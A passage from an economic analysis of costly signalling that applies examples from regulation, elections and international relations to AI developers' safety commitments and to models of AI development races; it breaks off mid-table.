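Arco was also partly trying to pre-empt rules that politicians were considering, which would have favoured methanol over gasoline and could have been much worse for an oil company. In the Los Angeles Times' *New Gasoline May Burn Clean as Methanol, Arco Says*, Arco estimated that a gasoline as clean as the leading methanol fuel would cost about 15 cents a gallon more than ordinary gasoline, while the methanol fuel would cost 25 to 40 cents more. Arco probably preferred a strict gasoline standard to any other outcome, and most wanted to avoid a methanol requirement.

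A firm that opposes a rule may still have the relevant technology, as Unocal did in 1991. Unocal had applied for a patent on cleaner gasolines, which might become more valuable under the new standards, but it spoke against the standards before and after the regulator adopted them. In 2004, defending itself before the Federal Trade Commission against a charge that it had misled the regulator, Unocal argued that its opposition was inconsistent with a plan to profit from the rule.

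### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and aerosols and damage the ozone layer. In 1980 it helped organise an industry alliance to resist further regulation, but in September 1986 it backed an international agreement to limit emissions. DuPont said at the time that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if companies had the right incentives, which neither the market nor regulation had given them.

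Denicolò, drawing on work by Lyon and Maxwell, describes DuPont as leaving the alliance to lobby for tighter rules and gaining market power from its patents on substitutes. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report instead that DuPont asked the alliance's members to support the change and revealed its own new position only after the alliance had announced one. In their account, DuPont preferred a treaty weakened by compromise to stricter American rules, which is closer to pre-empting strict regulation than to lobbying for it.

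They agree that DuPont expected to profit. Ordinary CFCs no longer earned much, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price. Only a few large companies had the engineering skill to make them. Customers would not buy the substitutes while CFCs were available, so the market depended on government action.

European producers took DuPont's new support for regulation as a signal of hidden capability, suspecting a technical breakthrough in substitutes. They seem to have been mostly wrong. A year later, in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, a DuPont spokeswoman said that production of alternatives was still five to seven years away. A company with a secret breakthrough might have said the same, but Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the decision to DuPont's general research strength and the limited progress it had already made. Competitors knew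 about its research strength, and DuPont had published findings on possible substitutes in 1980.

In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, although the Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut by 2000. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called this "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be ready soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out. This looks like an example of Denicolò's model, but new evidence of ozone loss had come out days before DuPont's announcement, and the company expected that evidence to bring tighter rules anyway.

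A firm that asks for regulation can't be sure of getting the version that favours it, and DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Electronics manufacturers, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped needing to clean their circuit boards. Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

### AI developers that ask for rules

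OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety in September 2026. The company may know that strict safety requirements are affordable and be signalling this to the government. Or it may want requirements that its competitors will find harder to meet, or a national law that will replace stricter state laws. Both can be true, since firm 1 in Denicolò's model gives the government useful information because it hopes to profit from the rule.

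The call itself was only a statement, and whether the government should believe it depends on how a costly rule would affect OpenAI. In the Cournot example, firm 1 gains from regulation only if its advantage c is greater than the cost θ. If the costly version of the technology cost 3/8 instead of 1/8, regulation would reduce firm 1's profit from 100 to 77. The firm would then ask for regulation only if the technology was cheap, so the government could believe the request. A request for safety rules is therefore most credible from a developer that would lose profit if the rules turned out to be expensive.

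A developer can provide stronger evidence by voluntarily doing what a law would require. For example, four companies gave METR access to their internal models in early 2026. Their cooperation suggests that a law requiring outside evaluation would not ruin a large developer, although someone would have to pay for evaluations on a larger scale. A regulator can learn that a rule is affordable even if every developer behaves the same way, but an outsider can't use the four companies' cooperation to tell which of them has the best models.

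Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause as Arco gave for not selling EC-X alone. A developer that won't pause alone might sincerely support a law requiring everyone to pause. But its refusal suggests that pausing is expensive, so the regulator should not take its support as evidence that a pause would be cheap.

Competitors' reactions also give evidence of a developer's motive for supporting a rule. If smaller developers oppose a rule that a large one supports, it becomes more plausible that the large one wants to raise its rivals' costs. A $10 million evaluation takes 1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $1 billion a year and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. If all the established developers support the rule, they may be trying to keep out newcomers, as firm 1 does in Denicolò's second example, or they may simply agree that the rule is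 needed.

Support for a rule could reveal a developer's capability. Suppose outsiders do not know c and think a developer is equally likely to have an advantage of 1/4 or none. If a rule costs 1/8 and developers care only about profit, those with the advantage gain 27 and support the rule, while those without it lose 23 and do not. Support would then prove that the developer had the advantage.

But c is an advantage in complying with the rule. It may come from safety skill, size or a large legal team. A developer can have all of these without having the best models.

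If the rule restricts only models above a danger threshold, supporting it may even be a sign of weakness. Suppose the strong developer has such a model and the weak one does not, so the rule adds 1/8 to the strong developer's costs and nothing to the weak one's. By the same formulas, the weak developer's profit rises from 100 to 127 and the strong one's falls to 56. Both may say they support the rule for the sake of safety, but the weak one would have a commercial reason to support it even if it did not care about safety.

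## What do commitments reveal in elections and in contests between states?

A firm that exceeds the rules may be trying to show a regulator what a new rule would cost. Politicians and governments also make promises to people who cannot see their ability, but those people often care at least as much about the politician's or government's intentions. An act can be good evidence of ability but no evidence of intentions, or the reverse.

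### Spending before an election

Governments often cut taxes or increase visible spending shortly before an election. Older theories generally explained this by assuming that voters are short-sighted. Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, showed that it can also happen when voters are rational. In his model, an incumbent knows how competently he runs the government, but voters do not. A competent incumbent provides more public services from the same taxes. Voters see taxes and everyday spending immediately but learn about public investment only after the election.

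Suppose a year's taxes pay for 120 units of services under a competent incumbent and 100 under an incompetent one. Ideally, both would put 50 units into investment, such as repairing bridges, and the rest into services voters can see. Voters would then see 70 units from a competent incumbent and 50 from an incompetent one. But an incompetent incumbent can also provide 70 visible units by cutting investment to 30.

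Suppose that cutting investment by s units does a net harm of s²/100 to everyone, including the incumbent, and that re-election is worth 9 to him. An incompetent incumbent can show 70 units by cutting investment by 20, which does him a harm of only 4, so he does it. A competent incumbent therefore has to show 80 to set himself apart. To match that, an incompetent one would have to cut 30, and the harm of 9 would cancel all he could gain. The competent one has to cut only 10, which does him a harm of 1. As with education in Spence's job market, the signal works because it is easier for the more able to send.

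Voters gain in this example, even though the competent incumbent neglects some bridges. Suppose half of all politicians are competent and a competent government is worth an extra 20 to voters over the next term. Voters keep a competent incumbent and replace an incompetent one with a challenger who has an even chance of being competent. This raises the chance of a competent government from 50% to 75%, which is worth 5. Half the time, voters lose 1 from the neglected investment, for an average loss of 0.5. A law against pre-election spending would prevent that loss but also remove the gain of 5, unless competent incumbents found another way to prove themselves.

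Lorca (2013) extends Rogoff's model and finds three possible outcomes, depending on how much politicians enjoy holding office and how likely unproductive politicians are to become productive. In one, nobody distorts the budget. In another, the result matches Rogoff's. In the third, only unproductive politicians distort the budget, so a burst of spending before an election is a sign of incompetence.

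Voters don't seem to reward deficit spending much. *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?* (Brender and Drazen, 2008) compared leaders' budget deficits with whether those leaders won re-election, using data from 74 countries between 1960 and 2003. It found no group of countries in which deficits helped, and in developed countries deficits made re-election less likely. One possible reason is that voters expect a deficit to mean higher taxes later.

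This tests Rogoff's theory only indirectly, because in his model an incumbent can impress voters by moving money from investment to visible services without borrowing more. But if most voters thought only competent governments could afford generous budgets before elections, we might expect deficits to help incumbents at least somewhere.

### Candidates who will not bend

A politician's platform can also be a signal. In *Signaling Character in Electoral Competition*, Kartik and McAfee (2007) assume that some candidates have character, meaning they always propose the policy they think best, while the others propose whatever is most likely to win. Voters cannot tell which candidates have character, but they prefer those who do, partly because they cannot monitor everything a politician will do in office.

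In the standard theory of elections, both candidates adopt the policy that the median voter likes best, because her vote decides the result. This prediction fails if voters also care about character. If every opportunist stood exactly in the centre, a candidate who stood slightly to one side would prove his character and win. Some opportunists therefore move away from the centre too.

The table shows how this works with three possible positions and 100 candidates, half of whom have character. The median voter's payoff from a candidate is 10 times the chance that he has character, minus her loss from his policy.

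| Position | Candidates with character | Opportunists | Chance of character | Loss from the policy | Median voter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 12 | 28 | 30% | 0 | 3 |
| Some way from the centre | 22 | 22 | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| Far from the centre | 16 | 0 | 100% | 8 | 2 |

Opportunists spread out until the median voter is indifferent between the first two positions. No opportunist takes the third, because even certain proof of character would not make up for such an unpopular policy. The 16 candidates with character who take it lose to anyone nearer the centre. Kartik and McAfee find that an opportunist is always at least as likely to win as a candidate with character, so a voter who can recognise character will not necessarily vote for it.

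In this example, the median voter gets 2.97 on average. If she voted on policy alone, all the opportunists would stand in the centre and she would get 2.66, so she gains a little from treating the platform as a signal. However, Kartik and Van Weelden find that informative cheap talk in elections can make voters either better or worse off than talk that conveys nothing, and that voters have more scope to benefit when politicians care more about their reputations.

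Kartik and McAfee also find that opportunists copy candidates with character more closely as voters care more about character. If character is worth 100 to the median voter instead of 10, the chance that a candidate has it is 47% if his position is in the centre, 49% if it is some way out and 55% if it is far out. She then learns almost nothing about his character from his position, even though character matters more to her.

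Kartik and McAfee give the Flemish Liberal Party in Belgium as an example. In 1994 the party promised to adopt whatever policies most Belgians favored in a public poll, and it lost badly. In 1999 it ran on a less centrist platform without such a poll, and it won. Kartik and McAfee suggest that part of the explanation is that voters saw the first campaign as evidence of a lack of character.

The signal in this model works because some candidates have no choice about what to say, not because sending it is easier for better candidates. It weakens as other candidates copy them. If some AI developers would delay a dangerous model regardless of how the delay affected their image, a delay could similarly be evidence of character, though not necessarily of capability.

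### Extreme positions

*Signaling Competence in Elections* (Honryo, 2013) adapts this model to competence, a trait much closer to capability. In Honryo's version, voters all want the policy that suits the circumstances, but only competent candidates know what the circumstances are.

Suppose the economy needs no change in government spending 60% of the time, an increase 20% of the time and a cut 20% of the time. The policies are −1 (a cut), 0 (no change) and 1 (an increase), and everyone's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from the right one. A candidate who doesn't know the state of the economy expects to lose 0.4 from no change and 1.4 from an increase, since he might increase spending when it should be cut. Honryo describes an extreme position as a risky gamble for such a candidate. A competent candidate who knows that the economy needs an increase doesn't face that risk.

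Voters therefore have reason to associate extreme positions with competence. But this also tempts a competent candidate to propose a change when he knows that none is needed. If 40% of candidates are competent, Honryo's model has an equilibrium in which competent candidates propose a change in half the cases where none is needed, while incompetent candidates never propose a change. On average, 28 out of every 100 candidates take an extreme position, and all of them are competent, compared with only 12 of the other 72.

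Despite this, a voter choosing between an extreme candidate and a moderate one is indifferent. She can be sure the extreme candidate is competent, but his policy has only an even chance of being right. If winning office is worth 5.6 on the same scale as the policy losses, she chooses the extreme candidate 60% of the time in equilibrium. If she chose him less often, competent candidates would stop taking extreme positions when they knew the economy needed no change.

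Voters gain less than they could from the candidates' knowledge. Their expected loss is 0.36, compared with 0.40 if every candidate proposed no change. It would be 0.14 if competent candidates always proposed the right policy and voters chose the extreme candidate whenever there was one. That happens if office is worth 2 or less to the candidates, because winning is then not worth the harm of a bad policy. When office is worth more, voters lose most of this benefit because competent candidates use their proposals to prove that they are competent.

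Honryo also finds equilibria in which incompetent candidates take extreme positions more often than competent ones, to exploit the good impression those positions make. Extreme positions still win more often in these equilibria, but they are weaker evidence of competence. An AI developer that takes an unusually drastic position on safety may likewise look well informed about what its models can do. Even if the developer is well informed, its position may be wrong.

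### Sunk costs and tied hands

States also try to show rivals what they can do or intend to do. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A state can sink costs, by spending something now that it will not get back whatever it does later, or it can tie its hands, by arranging to face a penalty if it breaks its word. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) added two more.

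| Kind of cost | When does the state pay? | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | The embarrassment of abandoning a public promise |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if it does go to war |

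An act can combine several of these. Mobilising troops sinks a cost and also makes fighting more attractive than before, relative to backing down, because the troops are ready.

A public promise constrains a government mainly through audience costs, the damage to its reputation if voters or other countries see it break its word. These costs are small if voters never cared about the promise or prefer the new policy.

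The same distinctions apply to AI developers. A developer sinks a cost when it delays a model and loses sales. It ties its hands when it makes a promise that would be embarrassing to break. A permanent safety team is an instalment cost because the developer has to keep paying for it. A deposit that the developer gets back if it keeps its promise is a reducible cost.

### A promise not to use an advantage

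*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to a possible future in which the United States develops powerful AI well before its rivals. Some people think this could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way over other states indefinitely. It is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might attack first to prevent it. The hidden trait in this case is the intentions of the United States, which would therefore like to convince rivals that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival.

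Patell and Guest model this as a game between a state and its rival. The state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state knows which. It can send a signal before the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the state gets the advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

Suppose a war costs each side 10. Using the advantage would gain an aggressive state 50 and a restrained one nothing, and it would cost the rival 100. If the rival will attack unless the state sinks a cost, a restrained state will accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state will accept up to 60, because it avoids the war and also gets to use its advantage, so it will match any sunk cost a restrained state would accept. Instalment costs fail to distinguish the two for the same reason, since the state bears them whether or not it uses the advantage.

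A tied-hands promise can be entirely credible without revealing anything about the state's type. If the penalty for breaking it is more than 50, even an aggressive state would leave its advantage unused. Both types make the promise, and the rival is safe without knowing which type it faces.

Patell and Guest find an exception in which tied hands do reveal a state's type. An aggressive state may be so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. If it would lose 15 by keeping the promise and leaving its advantage unused, at least 60 by breaking the promise, and 10 by refusing the promise and accepting a war, it does best to refuse, so only a restrained state makes the promise.

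### Why such a promise is hard to believe

Patell and Guest describe two problems that make such commitments difficult. In the first, the power-shift problem, a penalty that looks large today may look small once the state has its advantage. Suppose AI brings so much growth and military power that using the advantage would be worth 500 instead of 50. A penalty of 60 would outweigh a gain of 50 but not a gain of 500, so it would no longer deter a state that wanted to use its advantage.

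Audience costs may also shrink as the state's power grows. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but this matters little to a state that no longer needs their cooperation. Its own voters may not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefit. Patell and Guest still expect some audience costs, and cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) which found that such costs can make assurances credible. But they doubt that these costs are enough on their own.

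The second is the type-shift problem, which is that a restrained state may not stay restrained. New leaders may take over, or power may change the existing ones. In the example, the rival loses 10 by attacking and 100 if the state uses its advantage, so it should attack if it thinks the state is more than 10% likely to use it. Even a rival certain of the state's good intentions today would attack if it thought there was a 15% chance that the state would change and then use its advantage.

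The two problems are related. A penalty of more than 50 would restrain the state even if it became aggressive, so a change of intentions matters only if the penalty is too small. But the power shift might make it too small.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising ways around these problems. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. The penalty would not depend on anyone's opinion of the United States. But the chips would have to be worth more than the advantage gained by breaking the promise, and a state with overwhelming power might be able to take them back by force. Such an arrangement would also be well outside normal national security policy.

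An AI developer's promise to pause has similar problems. The developer may lose little more than goodwill by abandoning the pause, while the model that triggers it may be worth far more than any earlier one. The developer's leaders may also have changed by then. Even if they haven't, the promise can be an outdated signal of capability, because a developer that was well ahead when it made the commitment may have lost its lead a few months later.

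### When the hidden trait is strength

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that states often go to war because each has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak state may want to exaggerate its strength so that its rival gives way, and a strong one may want to look weak so that its rival does not prepare.

A state can show that it isn't bluffing by tying its hands, which means making a threat it would lose by abandoning. Suppose a state demands something worth 10 and spends 3 on mobilising its army. Of its possible rivals, 60% give way if they think the state is strong, and 40% resist whatever they think. A strong state breaks even in a war, apart from the 3 it spent on mobilising, so it expects to gain 3 overall. A weak state would lose a war badly, so it backs down if the rival resists. If it would lose 5 by backing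 down in public, it still expects to gain 1 by bluffing. If it would lose 10, it expects to lose 1 by bluffing, so it doesn't try.

The audience cost separates strong states from weak ones here because only a weak state expects to incur it. A promise of restraint, such as an AI developer's promise to pause, works very differently because it is easiest to keep for those with the least to give up. But a developer that publicly promises to release the best model in the world by June has staked its reputation on its capability.

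Silence is weaker evidence of having nothing to reveal when disclosure has drawbacks, as Grossman warned about sellers. Suppose that 50 of every 100 states have a secret weapon and can prove it by demonstrating the weapon. A demonstration deters rivals, which is worth 10 to the state, but it also helps them develop a defence. If the harm from this would exceed 10 for 30 of the armed states, only the other 20 demonstrate their weapons. Of the 80 silent states, 30 are armed, so a rival should lower its estimate of a silent state's chance of being armed only from 50% to 37.5%.

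A state that wants to hide its strength also has to be careful about how it promises restraint, because a commitment meant to reassure a rival about its intentions could alarm the rival about the state's capability. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could, for example, tighten congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they warn that this could signal that such weapons are on the way.

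Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The chance of all three is 12.5%, which is above the 10% threshold at which the rival attacks. If a new oversight rule lowers the chance of use to 30%, the overall chance falls to 7.5% and the rival doesn't attack. But if the rule also convinces the rival that the United States is 80% likely to get the advantage if it is possible, the overall chance is 12% and the rival still attacks.

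Patell and Guest think the benefits of such measures probably outweigh this risk, because new oversight rules are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming. If the rule raised the rival's estimate only from 50% to 55%, for instance, the total would be about 8%, still low enough to prevent an attack. A more specific commitment could reveal more. If a government promised never to use a particular kind of AI weapon that nobody knew it was developing, its rivals would have good reason to suspect it had one.

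## Do leaders in a technology race take more care, and do they want rivals to know?

If leading developers normally take more care than those behind them, outsiders can treat a developer's care as evidence that it is ahead, even if the developer doesn't intend it as a signal. Whether leaders are more careful depends on how the race works and on what each developer knows about its rivals.

### A race decided by capability minus safety

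*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

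A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it ranges from 0 to 1. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, it becomes slightly more likely to win. But if it would have won anyway, it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε times its chance of winning, so it is 0.9ε for a team with a 90% chance and 0.1ε for a team with a 10% chance. A team that will probably lose therefore risks less by lowering its safety, so it lowers it more.

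With two teams, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8. An outsider who could see a team's safety level could therefore work out its capability, unless the capability was 2 or more, because all such teams choose complete safety. No team in this model chooses its safety level to impress outsiders. If investors rewarded careful teams, weak teams would have a reason to add precautions for show, and outsiders could no longer work out capability this way.

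Now suppose the two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win only with a safety level below 0.3, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.3. Staying behind gives it half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.4, for a payoff better than the 0.35 it would get by staying behind. The leader therefore chooses 0.6. In general, its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

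Here the leader's care shows how long its lead is, as in the earlier example of a delayed model, but gives little information about its capability.

### When knowledge makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
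|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Of the three conditions, the safest is the one in which teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because each team then thinks it has an average chance of winning and so has something to protect. When teams know only their own capability, the danger is that a weak team wins, which happens only if all the others are weak too. When they know everyone's, the danger is a close race, which can also happen between strong teams.

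A wider range of capabilities makes both situations rarer, especially the first, which becomes much rarer. With two teams and an enmity of 1, doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter of its previous level if each team knows only its own capability, but to a little over half if each knows both. At lower enmity, as in the last row, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge because a follower has less reason to overtake.

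### How much a small lead matters

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They consider two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and give state 1 this chance of winning:

P = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

In this model, k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. A state whose k is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m becomes very large, the state with the higher k wins every time, and the model becomes the same as Armstrong's.

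Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a technology is new and nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased its spending. It later went ahead with the first test even though some of the physicists still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

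When decisiveness is close to 0, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances of winning, so leaders and followers both choose complete safety. Their level of care can show who is ahead only if the race is decisive enough to give at least one state a reason to cut corners.

Decisiveness also determines whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. (When m is 6, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.) Public knowledge is dangerous mainly because states that find they are almost level will sacrifice safety for a small advantage. They quickly stop as small advantages become less decisive. Under private knowledge, weak states take risks because they think they are probably behind, and this problem lessens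 more slowly as m falls.

In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI developers regularly published capability results while continuing to invest significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong's model predicts. They suggest that progress was uncertain enough to make cutting corners unattractive. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

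### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several historical races. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would believe it was far behind and give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, but the United States responded by building faster. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, while the United States had 40.

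This fits the prediction that a state will take more risks if it thinks it is behind but cannot see its rival's capability. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it had learned that it was ahead, so fear of being behind cannot be the whole explanation. The size and speed of the buildup also don't show that the missiles were built carelessly.

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, publicly demonstrated a real but fairly narrow lead. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but he then gave the American satellite programme more urgency, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret. It assembled the first in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to race.

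These cases suggest that showing a small lead can make rivals speed up. They are weaker evidence that leaders are more careful than followers, because they mostly concern speed and do not measure precautions.

### Careful followers

The models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's precautions matter, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests. Overall risk then rises, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

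If enmity is below its maximum, this change also affects which states are careful. A weak state will probably lose, so its precautions matter mostly because they make its rival's success safer, and it invests more in them than before. States of moderately high capability are then the most dangerous. An outsider who sees a very careful state cannot be sure whether it is far ahead or far behind.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a new technology before learning how to make it safe. It gives another reason to expect some followers to take care. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

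Fudenberg and Koh find a clearer difference between leaders and followers. In their model, the risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond the safety threshold, the level of technology that safety research can handle. A follower's progress increases its profits and adds no danger until it overtakes the leader, so a follower always races. In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the threshold, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. Both firms pause if they are level and not too far beyond the threshold.

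A firm that pauses alone in that equilibrium must therefore be the leader. But if the risk is low enough, both firms race in the only equilibrium of this kind, so an outsider can't conclude that a firm that keeps going is behind.

These predictions differ mainly in whether they assume a follower's own work can cause a disaster. If a less advanced model can help someone make a biological weapon, a follower has good reason to be careful with it. If only the most advanced models are dangerous, caution is better evidence that a developer is ahead.

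### A race in the laboratory

People may not behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

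Choosing Unsafe also increased a player's risk of a setback if he won or tied. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which he had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that a higher maximum risk would make players choose Unsafe less often, and that players' attitudes to risk would help predict their choices. But players in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and attitudes to risk made no significant difference.

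The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis done after these predictions had failed. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant at the 5% level when the analysis controls for the player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant without that control (p = 0.113).

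Leaders seemed to take less care if they had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, as each step ahead raised their estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again by nearly a fifth. The opponent's behaviour predicted a player's choice more reliably than position did. If a player was level with his opponent and had just chosen Safe, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe raised his odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80%.

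Over the whole race, winners generally chose Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because each Unsafe choice gained half a step. An outsider who looked only at the whole race could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how careful leaders are. Even if leaders become more careful once they are ahead, they may have got ahead by being less careful, so their record up to that point could make them look like followers.

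The experiment does not directly test whether more capable developers take more care. All players had the same abilities in the race, and a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than his opponent. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas the disaster in Armstrong's model harms everyone.

### Whether money buys safety

A developer with more money can afford both faster research and better precautions, but it may spend all the extra money on speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between research speed and precautions while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.

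They find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If the number of firms is above a critical level, the extra resources also raise the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. With fewer firms, they can lower that risk, because firms spend enough of them on precautions.

The critical number is also the point at which a firm can no longer expect to gain from success. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 200, and the firm that builds it gains 100 if all goes well. That firm can expect to lose 20, but a firm that stays out while another builds AGI can expect to lose 80. If AGI is coming anyway, and the risk is the same whoever builds it, each firm would rather be the one to build it.

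This result gives a reason to doubt that wealth and care always go together. An outsider who infers that a developer is well funded because it takes precautions may be right in an industry of three developers but wrong in an industry of ten. The result concerns the combined resources of all firms, however, so it does not prove that a rich developer will be more careful than a poor one in the same industry.

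Harris School of Public Policy (2026) also reports, from the same work, that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can gain. A developer could therefore make a safety commitment to slow its rivals down, whether or not it is technically strong.

### Does a leader want its rivals to know?

In Armstrong's model, openness about capabilities helps a leader that is far ahead and hurts one that is only slightly ahead. Suppose there are two developers, enmity is 1, and capability ranges from 0 to 2. If neither knows the other's capability, a developer with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8. Against a rival with a capability of 0.4, it wins and expects a payoff of 0.8. If both capabilities were known, it could see that it was 1.2 ahead, choose complete safety and get 1. But if the rival's capability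 were 1.5, openness would reduce both the developer's safety level and its payoff from 0.8 to 0.1.

The developer doesn't know in advance which kind of rival it has, so its expected payoff is an average over the possible rivals: 0.64 if capabilities stay private and 0.55 if both become public. For a developer with the maximum capability of 2, the expected payoffs are 1 and 0.75. Developers with capabilities of 1 or less expect the same payoff either way. Strong developers therefore lose the most from openness in a winner-takes-all race where even the smallest lead decides the winner. Openness would be more attractive in a race where a small lead matters less, because it can lower the risk of disaster there.

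In other markets, a strong firm often wants its rivals to know it is strong. *Advertising and limit pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1988) studies an established firm that wants to convince a potential competitor that its costs are low. The firm charges less and advertises more than it otherwise would, as if its costs were even lower than they are. It does not spend money on advertising that attracts no customers.

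An AI developer that wanted to discourage its rivals would probably do something similar by releasing an excellent model at a low price. Delaying the model would leave customers to the rivals for longer. So if a leader delays, it probably has a reason other than making its rivals give up.

### Investors and rivals see the same act

A developer that wants to impress investors also has to consider what its rivals will learn. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a firm that needs to raise money and knows more about its business than outsiders do. Investors and a competitor both see the terms on which the firm raises money, and the competitor's response affects how much the firm earns.

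They conclude that in the reasonable equilibria, the firm's financing reveals or conceals information, whichever makes its expected profits higher. These profits are counted before payments to investors and averaged over the types of firm it might be. The table gives two examples in which half of all developers are strong.

| How the rival responds if it knows the developer's type | Profits of strong and weak if their types are hidden | Profits if their types are known | Average if hidden and if known | Expected outcome |
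|---|---|---|---|---|
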